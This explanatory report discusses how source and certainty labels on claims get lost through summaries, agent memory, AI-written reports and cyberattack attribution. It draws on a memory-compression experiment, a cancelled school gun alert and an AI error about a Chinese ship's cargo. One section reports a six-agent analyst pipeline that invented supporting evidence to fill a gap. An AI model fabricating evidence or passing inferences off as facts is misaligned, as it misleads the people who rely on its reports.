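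Some parts of the first format have better evidence than others. The experiment on the intelligence scale gives good support for printing the range beside "probably". Steyvers and colleagues' results on length give some support for keeping the text short. The evidence for including the excerpt is mainly that a few users said they wanted it. Nobody has tested whether readers notice a "Not checked" line or act on it.

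There is less evidence for the panels. None of these experiments separated hits from conclusions on the screen, and the nearest comparison, the diagram of arguments, led people to check less without improving their decisions. Tidy panels could reassure the officer in the same way. The case for the lock rests on the police arrests and on reasoning about incentives, not on a trial. Until somebody compares the panels with running text, running text is the safer choice for most purposes, and a bank can add the lock to it without adopting the panels.

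## Keeping the mark attached when an output is passed on

Others will usually use the Halden Marine answer after the compliance officer does. The officer may paste it into the customer's file, a colleague may summarize the file, and an AI agent may store one line of the summary. Each of these steps can accidentally remove the mark.

Copying usually keeps the words but loses coloured backgrounds, icons and panels, and pasting as plain text removes links too. Someone writing a summary is more likely to cut "according to the minutes" than "sanctions". In translation, the mark may depend on grammar that the other language lacks. In German, "Halden Marine unterliegt Sanktionen" means that the firm is under sanctions, while changing the verb to "unterliege" means that somebody says it is. English has no equivalent verb form, so a translation of the second version that omits a word like "reportedly"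 presents hearsay as fact.

An agent's memory is a store of notes that software feeds back to the model in later sessions. Space is limited, so a model shortens the notes before storing them. When one model hands its work to another, the second often receives the text without the log of how it was produced.

### From "mentioned with" to "linked to"

Suppose a program accurately describes the string match. The description then passes through a summary, an agent's memory and a second model that writes customer profiles.

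| Step | Text | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Halden Marine is mentioned with sanctions in the minutes of 14 March (match only)." | |
| Summary | "Halden Marine was mentioned in connection with sanctions." | The label, the document and the date |
| Memory | "Halden Marine: sanctions connection." | The word "mentioned" |
| Profile | "Halden Marine is linked to sanctions." | Any sign that the claim was about words in a file |

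The error starts with the phrase "in connection with", which can mean that two words appear in the same document or that a firm is linked to a crime. The memory note drops the word that pointed to the first meaning, and the second model reasonably uses the other one. A check that compares each text only with the one before it might miss the error at all three steps, but comparing the profile with the minutes would expose it.

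The profile is now a document in the bank's files. If another system finds it, the software will label the sentence "retrieved" and "supported". Both labels will be correct by the definitions given earlier, even though the sentence began as a pattern match and nobody has gathered any evidence.

### What survives when a model shortens its notes

Alex Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested which ways of writing a mark survive this kind of compression. In a companion paper, Kwon had found that 55 percent of memory notes drawn from conversational hearsay lost the words showing where a claim came from or how doubtful it was, compared with 7 percent of notes drawn from business email.

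The new experiment used 60 short claims about subjects such as projects, medicine, news and scheduling. Kwon wrote two versions of each claim with identical information. One version had the source and the doubt in brackets after the claim, and the other had them on separate, labelled lines. For example, in the labelled version of a claim that a patient had a penicillin allergy, Kwon named the patient's adult son on the SOURCE line and noted on the CERTAINTY line that nobody had checked the report against the medical records.

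A model then compressed the note and seven unrelated ones, such as the time of a weekly meeting, into a memory with a limit of either 25 or 12 words. In a separate run, a model that saw only the memory and the claim to look for judged whether the memory stated the claim as fact, qualified it, or omitted it. Kwon later added four more versions to find out which feature of the format mattered. The table shows the share of memories that still included the claim and qualified it.

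| How the note gave the source and doubt | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In brackets after the claim | 14% | 41% |
| In brackets, plus an irrelevant sentence | 15% | 31% |
| The same words without brackets | 21% | 54% |
| On separate lines without labels | 21% | 43% |
| In full sentences ("This came from…") | 34% | 54% |
| In labelled fields | 30% | 56% |

Labelled fields beat brackets by about 15 points on both models. On Haiku they did better for 37 claims and worse for 2, and on Sonnet they did better for 30 and worse for 8. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running them on Haiku, and got almost the same gap, 28.6 percent against 13.1.

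Omitting a claim is less dangerous than repeating it without the doubt, because a missing claim can't mislead anyone. With the 25-word limit, Haiku stored the bracketed claims as plain fact 28 percent of the time and the labelled ones 11 percent of the time. The omission rates were closer, at 52 percent for bracketed claims and 45 percent for labelled ones.

Extra length did not explain the result. The version with the irrelevant sentence was the longest, averaging 125 characters against 115 for the labelled fields, but it did no better than plain brackets. On Sonnet it did worse, though a simpler check that used no model suggested the opposite, so Kwon concludes only that length doesn't help. Adding labels to otherwise similar lines improved results by 10 points on Haiku and 13 on Sonnet. Beyond that, Haiku kept more marks when full sentences stated them, while Sonnet improved mainly when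 the brackets were removed.

Kwon compares the labelled format to languages whose grammar requires speakers to show how they know something. In English, the words that do this are optional, so they are easy to delete.

The experiment is careful but narrow. Both models come from Anthropic and are no longer current, Kwon wrote all the claims, and the word limits were severe. With looser limits the difference was small. An early version with only ten claims showed a gap of 3.7 points, which could have been chance. The scoring seems sound, since Kwon's blind reading of 50 memories matched the model's in 86 percent of cases, although Kwon was not a neutral second reader.

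The result supports writing marks as labelled fields or plain sentences, but marks can still be lost in either format. Even with the best format, about two thirds of Haiku's memories had lost the claim or its qualification. Repairing a note before it is compressed again may not help much. In a pilot with ten notes, software prompted the model to restore missing qualifications, and the model did so in eight. It added them in brackets, but the next compression removed them, and none of the final results changed.

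### The cancelled gun alert

A correction can get lost in the same way as a label. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, an AI system that searches school camera images for guns, flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The student, Taki Allen, was holding a bag of chips. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gave this sequence in a joint statement with the police and a county councilman:

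- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a police facilitator reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17: The principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police drew their guns on Allen at least 17 minutes after staff cancelled the alert. Under the school system's rules, a cancelled alert leads to no further action, and principals receive alerts only for their information.

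Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened a link in a text, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

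The inspector general also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag. A company spokesperson had attributed the alert to lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). That is a fair description of the detection step, because the software sent the alert for review and the reviewers corrected the mistake within two minutes, but it doesn't cover what happened to the copies of the alert.

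Allen and three other teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. According to *Omnilert*, a page by their lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, they allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, without checking whether the alert was still active. They allege that the officer forwarded it to the county police, who handcuffed and searched all four teenagers. They also allege that school officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (2026). The school system, however, describes a procedure in which trained staff validate or cancel each alert.

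On the undisputed facts, the correction was quick and accurate, and it reached the principal's phone before the call to the school's officer. It still didn't determine what the police did, because no step between the principal and the patrol car depended on it. Omnilert's own record listed the alert as cancelled the whole time. As the claim was passed on, it grew from an alert awaiting review into a report of a person with a weapon, much as "mentioned with" became "linked to".

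Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent had required a call to the police. That was a good reason to find out the result of the review first, even though it isn't a false alarm rate. The school system responded by retraining administrators and its police partners. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. Those changes seem more promising than retraining because they don't rely on a principal remembering a training session during an apparent emergency.

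### Putting the label in words or in fields

The simplest way to keep a mark attached is to make it part of the sentence: "The minutes of 14 March record that the committee rejected sanctions against Halden Marine." The mark then survives when the sentence is copied, printed, read out over the phone or opened in different software. But any person or model that rewrites the sentence can remove the source, and software will often miss the loss. Kwon's detector, which looks for hedges and attributions in free text, finds only about half of them.

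Structured fields are easier to check because a program can confirm that a record has a source, a date and a level of certainty without interpreting any prose. Kwon's checker also rejects "asserted" as the certainty of a claim if it can detect that the source hedged. In the compression experiment, however, the fields were ordinary text that the model could delete. A safer design gives the model only the claim to shorten, and the software copies the fields unchanged to the new version.

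This design has its own problems:

- **A field can be wrong.** A rumour marked "asserted" is worse than one with no mark, and a program that checks only whether the field is filled in will accept it.
- **Sources can disagree.** Three of the six claims on which Kwon's labelled format did worst had conflicting sources, such as a sales team that named Helsinki as the office in charge and an account plan that named Berlin. A single source field has no proper place for both.
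- **The claim can change under the label.** Software could faithfully carry "match" forward and end up attaching it to "Halden Marine is linked to sanctions". The record should therefore keep the original wording as well.
- **The fields stop at the edge of the system.** An email, a screenshot or a phone call won't carry them.

The last problem is a reason to combine the two methods. The software can carry the fields inside the bank's systems and write the most important ones into the text whenever someone exports an answer. An alert image could likewise have "Unreviewed, check current status" printed across it, so that a screenshot would include the warning.

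### Inheriting the weakest label

A label is easy to carry forward if its claim isn't combined with others. When a model combines several claims, the software needs a rule for labelling the result. A cautious rule gives a derived claim the weakest label among its inputs.

The rule works better for support labels than for origin labels because "match", "retrieved" and "recalled" don't form a scale from weak to strong. For origin, the software can keep the first label alongside the latest one. The sentence in the customer profile would then be labeled "retrieved, originally a match", which would have prevented the false promotion described above.

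When applied to support, the rule soon marks nearly everything as doubtful. Suppose one input in ten is unsettled, the unsettled inputs are spread at random, and each sentence of a long report draws on 20 inputs. Then about 88 percent of sentences (1 − 0.9²⁰) would have at least one unsettled input, and readers would have good reason to ignore a mark that appears so often.

The rule also discourages corroboration. If the minutes establish that the committee rejected sanctions and an anonymous blog repeats it, the blog weakens the label, and the system could strengthen it by deleting the blog. Jiao and colleagues' distinction between joint and redundant sources fixes this. A claim should take the weakest label among the inputs it needs together, but the strongest among alternatives that would each be enough alone. Someone then has to decide which inputs are joint and which are redundant, and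 a model that does this will sometimes get it wrong.

The rule is also too lenient in another way. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, whereas taking the weakest input would give 90 percent. The weakest input sets only an upper limit, so the software shouldn't convert an inherited label into a probability.

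It must also be possible to upgrade a label, or a claim marked as doubtful early on will stay that way even after new evidence supports it. A workable rule is that a support label can rise only when somebody adds evidence, not when somebody rewrites the sentence. If the officer opens the two missing Halden files and finds no new decision, "The later minutes contain no new decision" changes from unsettled to supported. The conclusion that the firm is free of sanctions stays unsettled until somebody checks the other governments' lists.

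### Withdrawing a claim from everyone who has it

If the committee corrects its minutes, or a reviewer finds that the profile's "linked to" was wrong, everyone who received the claim needs to know. The software has to record who received it, and can use the provenance record to find later claims that depended on it. It can't find a forwarded email or a sentence someone remembers from a meeting. The inspector general suggested reconsidering how widely alerts are sent, and sending them to fewer people would also leave fewer copies to withdraw.

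The Kenwood case shows that delivering the notice isn't enough. It is better to require the person about to act to check the current status. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to verify an alert's status before sending officers. It also recommends that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, a status check at 7:17 would have shown that the alert had been cancelled 11 minutes earlier. The bank's payment lock could likewise check for withdrawn inputs before anyone holds or releases money.

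A cancellation can also be wrong. If reviewers dismissed an image of a real gun, a dispatcher who treated their decision as final would keep the police away from an armed person. The Lawyers' Committee would let designated reviewers agree to override a cancellation, which is sensible if the dispatcher can reach them in a minute or two. A dispatcher who can't reach them, or can't open the status record, still has to decide whether to send officers. If the dispatcher sends them, they should at least be told that the report began as an AI alert, that staff cancelled it or that nobody could confirm its status, and whether any person has actually seen a gun.

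## Attribution failures in intelligence work

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had listed components of a nuclear weapons program among its cargo. An AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Unlike at Kenwood High School, where staff had cancelled the alert but the cancellation got lost, officials here, by CNN's account, didn't know until shortly before the operation that a chatbot had produced the claim.

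Intelligence analysts often have to identify something unseen from fragments of evidence, such as a cargo from a shipping list or an attacker from a piece of malicious software. The ship report was mainly a failure of source attribution (linking a statement to the document it came from). Cyberattack investigators face a further problem with actor attribution (naming who carried out an act) because an attacker can forge the fragments.

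### The Chinese ship

The fullest summary of CNN's account is ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). It gives this sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar data) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo.
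3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake, and called the operation off.

A different mark could have stopped the error at each of the first four steps.

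| Step | Missing mark |
|---|---|
| The analyst queries the chatbot about the manifest | The manifest's own wording, labelled "retrieved" |
| The chatbot reaches a conclusion about the cargo | "Judgment", with a likelihood and the documents and assumptions behind it |
| AI formats the finding as a report | "An AI system reached this conclusion; no analyst has checked it", in the body of the text |
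| The report circulates and forces prepare to board | "Unchecked", and a lock on the operation until somebody has compared the claim with the manifest |

This table is a reconstruction. Nobody has published the report, so it may have contained caveats that CNN's sources did not mention. But officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they looked closely, which suggests that the report had no prominent notice of it.

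The label on the chatbot's conclusion would probably have mattered most. A shipper is unlikely to write "nuclear weapons components" on a manifest, so the claim was almost certainly an inference from a more ordinary item, perhaps combined with an intercepted message. Many industrial goods have both civilian and military uses, so the step from the item to its purpose was the one to check. A report that gave the item and the inference separately would have shown the next reader which step to check.

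The formatting step added no evidence, but, as ynet points out, it produced the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, likewise thinks the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. In most offices, people ask questions about a colleague's rough note that they wouldn't ask about a finished report. If the chatbot's first answer contained a "may" or a "possibly", the rewriting could also have removed it, as happened to many of the qualifications in Kwon's compression experiment. It is not known whether that happened here.

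### What rests on anonymous sources

Four unnamed people familiar with the episode spoke to CNN. According to the CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other source said that military planes were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

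This is a reasonable basis for believing that the military nearly boarded a ship because of an AI error. It is a weaker basis for the details, and several important ones are missing:

- **The cargo.** CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Its sources say that the identification was wrong, but nobody has said publicly what the right one was.
- **The chatbot.** CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial product or a government system. If it really searched classified databases, an ordinary public website seems unlikely, but a commercial model installed on a government network would fit.
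- **The kind of error.** The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the chatbot as having made up its conclusion. It may instead have drawn a bad inference from a real item.

The remedy depends on the kind of error. Anyone who compared the report with the manifest would have noticed an invented item. But if the chatbot misjudged the purpose of a real item, the wording would have matched, and only a specialist in such equipment could have corrected the conclusion.

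Many outlets carried the story within days, but they were all repeating CNN, so they count as one source. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote a letter asking for inspectors general to investigate, citing "public reports" of the episode. Their letter adds no independent confirmation, though an investigation might. Readers could easily take it as confirmation because all three senators hold senior positions on committees that oversee the military or intelligence agencies.

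The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no joint guidelines for catching them. Neither the number of earlier errors nor the number of correct AI-assisted reports is public, so the episode can't show how often such errors occur.

The senators' letter also mentions a US strike on Minab, in Iran, where an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a somewhat different account, based on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Investigators of a strike on an Iranian school, which killed an estimated 120 children, found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that its systems did not share information. In this account, the analyst had identified the building correctly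 but the people choosing targets never saw the note, which makes the case closer to Kenwood than to the ship case. It is also unclear from this account how much AI contributed to the failure.

### How investigators name an attacker

Someone who breaks into a computer network rarely leaves a name. Investigators compare what the attacker left behind with records of earlier attacks, mostly in these three areas:

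- **Code.** Software compares functions, encryption routines, file names and traces of the programming tools with those in a library of known malware.
- **Infrastructure.** Attackers control their malware through servers and web domains, and may use the same ones twice or register several with the same details.
- **Techniques.** An attacker might always send a certain kind of infected document, then steal passwords, then move through the network in a certain way. Investigators often describe these habits using ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American nonprofit MITRE.

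Each comparison produces only a match. To name the attacker, the investigator has to infer first that the new attack belongs to a known cluster of attacks, then that one group of people carried out the whole cluster, and then that the group works for a particular government. Security companies draw the boundaries of these clusters differently and give them different names, so "the same group" may not mean the same thing in two reports.

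The value of a match depends on how often other attackers would produce it. Suppose investigators consider five groups equally plausible at first, which puts the odds on Group A at 1 to 4. They then find a piece of code that appears in 60 percent of Group A's attacks. As with the name matcher, they multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

| Share of the other groups' attacks that contain the code | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it was Group A |
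|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 88% |
| 20% | 3 | 43% |
| 60% | 1 | 20% |

In the last row, the code has become so common that finding it adds no evidence. The comparison software would report the same similarity in all three rows, because it compares files and has no information about who else has the code.

Different attackers use the same tools for ordinary reasons. Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from a computer's memory, is free to download, and both criminals and government hackers use it. Attackers also copy code from one another, and imitators can copy a group's methods from the detailed analyses that security companies publish.

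Infrastructure can mislead in the same way. In October 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group widely linked to Russia, had taken over tools and servers belonging to Iranian hackers and used them against its own targets. A victim who traced the attack to those servers would have found a real Iranian connection and could easily have wrongly blamed Iran.

Planted clues are worse than shared ones because the attacker chooses them to mislead the investigator. Ten clues may point the same way because one person planted them all, so counting them as independent evidence would make a false conclusion look nearly certain. Investigators can judge each clue by how hard it would have been to fake. A file name is easy to fake, while a server that the attacker was already using two years earlier is hard to plant afterwards.

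### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled much of the organizers' computer network. Wi-Fi failed, and the official website went down, so some spectators couldn't print their tickets. The security company Cisco Talos named the malware Olympic Destroyer. Within days, researchers had matched parts of it to groups in three countries:

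| Resemblance | Where it pointed |
|---|---|
| File names and a file-wiping routine like those in attacks on banks | Lazarus, a North Korean group |
| Code for stealing passwords and for generating encryption keys | APT3 and APT10, two Chinese groups |
| Ways of spreading through a network like those of NotPetya, malware that had caused enormous damage in 2017 | Russia |

Talos reviewed these clues that month in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer?* and declined to name an attacker. Much of the password code probably came from Mimikatz, a public program, so its overlap with APT3's tool may have meant only that both used Mimikatz. Talos was right not to name an attacker on the evidence available, and its report is a good example of an output that leaves the question open but is still useful to readers.

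The strongest clue was the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to the programs they build. It records which versions of the tools the programmer used, and few people outside the field know it exists. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the Rich header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus program. On its own, the match looked like nearly conclusive evidence against North Korea.

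In *The Devil's in the Rich Header*, published in March 2018, Kaspersky reported that the header recorded an older set of tools than the one that had evidently built the rest of the program. The most likely explanation was that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program into this one, hoping that an expert would find it.

A perfect match can therefore mislead. The headers were identical, but a copied header can't show who wrote the program, which is what the investigators wanted to know. Looking for evidence against the claim exposed the forgery. Searching for more resemblances to Lazarus might well have turned up more planted clues.

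Better evidence came from infrastructure. Andy Greenberg's 2019 WIRED article *The Untold Story of the 2018 Olympics Cyberattack* describes how Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, started with an infected Word document linked to the attack. Whoever made it had hidden the malicious part with a freely available tool, so it seemed useless as a clue. But Matonis found other documents prepared in the same distinctive way, some of them aimed at Ukrainian targets. He traced the servers they used to a domain that had also appeared in the 2016 intrusions into American state election systems, which US officials had attributed to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A forger would have had to prepare that connection long before the Olympics.

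In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers over Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya and other attacks, and accused them of imitating Lazarus. Britain blamed the GRU on the same day. Russia denies involvement and the charges have not been tested at trial, but they are consistent with evidence that private researchers had found independently.

Researchers took weeks to expose the forgery, and charges followed more than two years later. A government that wanted to retaliate in the first week could have blamed any of three countries on the basis of real matches. This is a strong reason for attribution tools to display "code resembles a Lazarus program" and "Lazarus carried out the attack" as separate claims, and to leave the second unsettled until someone has considered whether the similar code could have been shared or planted.

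### Language models and threat reports

Security companies publish far more reports on attacks than anyone can read, so language models are an obvious tool for extracting the facts and perhaps for suggesting who was responsible. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested models on 350 reports, asking them to extract facts such as the attacking group's name and the software flaws it had exploited. The researchers also repeated questions to see whether the answers changed, and compared the models' confidence with their accuracy.

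The models did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers, and were overconfident. Worked examples in the prompt and additional training helped only partly. The inconsistency is a particular problem for intelligence work because two analysts who gave a model the same report could receive different facts without knowing it.

The three models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024. Current models are much more capable and have improved a great deal at tasks such as extracting facts from a long document. The title should therefore be read as a finding about the 2024 models, and a builder would have to repeat the test on a current one.

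An earlier test, *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024), came closer to actor attribution. It gave models 50 reports on attacks, with the names that would reveal the answer removed, and asked who was responsible. GPT-4 named the right group in about half of the cases. Most of its other answers were "plausible", meaning that they named a group related to the right one. A plausible answer may help an analyst who wants a list of suspects, but it is dangerous in a finished report because it reads the same as a correct one.

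*AURA* (2025) describes a more elaborate system, in which several AI agents divide the work. They rewrite the details of an attack as search queries, retrieve records of known groups from a database, name a group, and write a justification. On a set of recent attacks, the system's attributions were fairly consistent and its justifications agreed with expert reasoning. Retrieval helps because an analyst can open the records the system used.

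But for most attacks, tests of this kind can only score answers against the attribution that a security company or government has published. A high score therefore shows agreement with published attributions, including any that are wrong. If a report on the attack was in a model's training data, the model may have recalled the answer instead of inferring it from the evidence, and the score would be the same.

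Planted clues can also produce a false match. If an analyst had run a system like AURA on Olympic Destroyer in February 2018, it would have searched its database for similar file names and wiping routines and probably retrieved Lazarus, because the attackers had chosen those features to produce that match. Its written justification could still have been accurate throughout and cited real records. A more capable model might not have done better unless someone had asked it to look for signs of forgery and given it the file itself, since the mismatch in the Rich header was visible only there.

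A better test would include attacks with forged clues and attacks by groups missing from the database, and would give credit for answering "undetermined". A system that can only choose among known groups will attribute every new attacker's work to one of them. Fox's prompt imposed a similar limit by allowing ChatGPT to answer only "Yes" or "No".

### Invented evidence in an analyst pipeline

Dividing analysis among several agents can also hide where the evidence came from. In June 2026 the practitioner Dimyanoglu described a pipeline of six AI agents, meant to do an analyst's work, that filled gaps in the material with invented evidence. This was a single test by one person, so it can't show how often such pipelines fail or whether a different design would have done better.

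Each agent in a pipeline receives a document from the previous one and has to produce the next. If the second agent's instructions require "three pieces of supporting evidence" and the first agent found only two, the second agent may invent a third that fits. The next agent cannot distinguish it from the other two. By the time a person reads the final assessment, several agents may have cited the invented item, and it will look well established.

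Hirsch and colleagues' method of tracing each sentence back through the agents would expose the item, because the trail would end at an agent's output instead of a document. A simpler safeguard is for the software to reject any evidence that lacks a stored document's identifier, and to let every agent return "nothing found". The later agents then have only two pieces of evidence, which may be too few to support a conclusion.

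A person can also become a link in this kind of chain, so having a human in the process helps only if that person checks the output against something else. In the ship episode, the analyst fed a conclusion from one use of AI into another, and the formatted report gave the next reader no obvious reason to distinguish that conclusion from the original intelligence.

### What US rules already require

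*ICD 203*, ODNI's directive on analytic standards for American intelligence, applies to the finished product whatever tools the analyst used. It requires analysts to separate information from judgments, and the first of its nine tradecraft standards requires them to identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe what affects the quality of those sources. An analyst who followed that standard in the ship case would have had to describe the manifest, the other intelligence and the chatbot.

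A newer directive deals with AI specifically. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed three days before the change of administration in January 2025, contains several rules that bear on the marking of claims:

- People remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI.
- They must be able to review, challenge and reject what an AI system recommends.
- Anyone who receives intelligence data that AI "produced or substantially influenced" must be told, for example by a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.
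- Agencies must keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable.
- Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can meet the standards in ICD 203 and the sourcing rules in a companion directive, ICD 206.

The directive also requires agencies to track "AI provenance" and keep a registry of models. These records cover a model's history, which is useful if the model turns out to be faulty, but they don't show where a particular claim came from.

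If the report in the ship case had carried the notice to recipients, commanders would have known that AI had substantially influenced it and might have looked at it more closely before any aircraft took off. But a single notice covers the whole document, so a report in which AI corrected the layout could carry the same watermark as one in which AI identified the cargo. Marking the sentence about the cargo would be more useful.

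It is also unclear whether the directive covered this analyst. It applies to the US intelligence community, and Special Operations Command is not itself one of its 18 members. The directive also exempts AI that is free and publicly available on ordinary terms, provided no agency has modified it and staff use it lawfully. If the analyst used a free commercial chatbot, the notice requirement might not have applied even at an intelligence agency, although ICD 203 still would have.

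The current force of ICD 505 is uncertain too. The new administration at first made only technical amendments, removing references to diversity policies. But the directive relies on National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 document on AI in national security, for its minimum practices for managing risk, and IANS reports that the senators criticized the administration for revoking that memorandum. The directive therefore requires agencies to follow practices in a withdrawn document, though the revocation doesn't automatically cancel the directive, and its rules on accountability and notices don't depend on the memorandum for their wording.

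The Pentagon's own principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. But according to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' outputs.

### Whether the existing standards are enough

One view is that the standards are sound and people only have to apply them. The history of ICD 203 supports this. Congress required such standards in 2004, after an intelligence estimate wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programs for weapons of mass destruction. Part of the evidence was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy correctly considered them better suited to rockets. No AI was involved, but the error closely resembles the ship report. In both cases,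 an inference about the purpose of an ordinary object led to a conclusion about nuclear weapons. A rule written to prevent that kind of mistake should work whether a person or a chatbot draws the inference.

The senators come close to this view when they write that "strong tradecraft standards" should keep AI errors out of every intelligence product that agencies distribute. But they also want more governance of AI, so they don't think the existing text is enough. Taken literally, their goal is unattainable, since no standard has kept out all human errors.

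The opposing view is that the standards assume a human author and need revision. Gerald McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, argues for this in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). He points out that ICD 203 does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis, and he wants it to make clear that the human analyst owns the assessment.

Gerald McMahon also sets out what an AI tool would have to do for an analyst to use it and still comply with the third standard. It would need to cite documents that the analyst can open, put exact wording in quotation marks, and keep its assumptions consistent unless new information changes them. His most useful requirement is that the tool be able to report facts without characterizing them. In his example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street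 and stopped at the side of the road. A tool that summarizes this as "drove evasively" adds an interpretation that isn't in the report. It may include that interpretation, but only separately and with a source that explains why such driving suggests an attempt to lose a follower. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should change its conclusion.

This applies almost directly to the ship. The item on the manifest corresponds to the stop lights, and "nuclear weapons components" corresponds to "evasively". Under the fourth standard, which covers alternatives, the tool would also have to give another plausible explanation for the item, state the assumptions behind that explanation, and say why it is less convincing.

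McMahon suggests that a prompt could tell the tool to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgments. That would be better than nothing, but models label their own claims unreliably, so the software should confirm that everything under the heading "information" appears in a stored document.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a research question from an Air Force intelligence staff about how to verify that a language model meets ICD 203's requirements for objectivity, political independence and traceable sources. It has no results yet. The staff think the ability to summarize everything the agencies know about a topic is too useful to ignore. But a model can produce different outputs from the same input and may invent its sources, and the staff say nobody would trust a human analyst who did that.

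CIA deputy director Michael Ellis expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. He says analysts are already experimenting with ways to validate and cite what it produces. The article recommends that agencies deliberately redesign their standards rather than abandon them. The questions it considers unresolved include how much confidence should accompany an AI system's conclusions and how analysts should distinguish a machine's synthesis from human judgment.

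A practical objection to relying on any written standard is that analysts may not use it. An analyst writing in The Cipher Brief says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used ICD 203's framework for expressing probability, because it is restrictive and cumbersome. This is one person's experience with one part of the directive, but it suggests that adding paragraphs to ICD 203 would change little unless the software made the rules easy to follow.

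Another objection is that there may be no time to check. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues, following Kent, that an analysis is useless if it arrives after the decision. According to the article that quotes Ellis, AI supported American strikes on roughly 13,000 Iranian targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Nobody could investigate that many targets the way Kaspersky investigated one piece of malware. But some decisions are less urgent than others. In the ship episode, officials had time to examine the report and found the error before anyone boarded. They could have examined it before the planes took off, and acting on a false report could have started a fight with a nuclear-armed country.

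On balance, the existing standards would have prevented the ship report if the analyst had followed them. They already require analysts to describe their sources and separate facts from conclusions, including when they use a chatbot's answer. But the revisers are right that an analyst who adopts a chatbot's answer may not know which parts are information and which are judgments, and so could break the rule while trying to follow it.

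That gap calls for a short amendment more than a new set of standards. Before an analyst presents a statement from an AI system as underlying information, the analyst should have to open the document it came from and record having done so. If there is no such document, the statement has to appear as an AI system's inference. The reporting software could enforce this by refusing to produce the standard format until each important claim has one or the other. For the ship, the result might have read like this, with an invented item number in place of the unknown cargo:

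> The manifest lists item 14 (page 3, which an analyst has read). An AI system inferred from the manifest and two intercepted messages that item 14 is for a nuclear weapons program. No specialist has checked this inference. Item 14 also has common industrial uses.

A commander who read that would probably still have wanted to act quickly. The obvious first action would have been to call a specialist.

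## Testing whether the marking works

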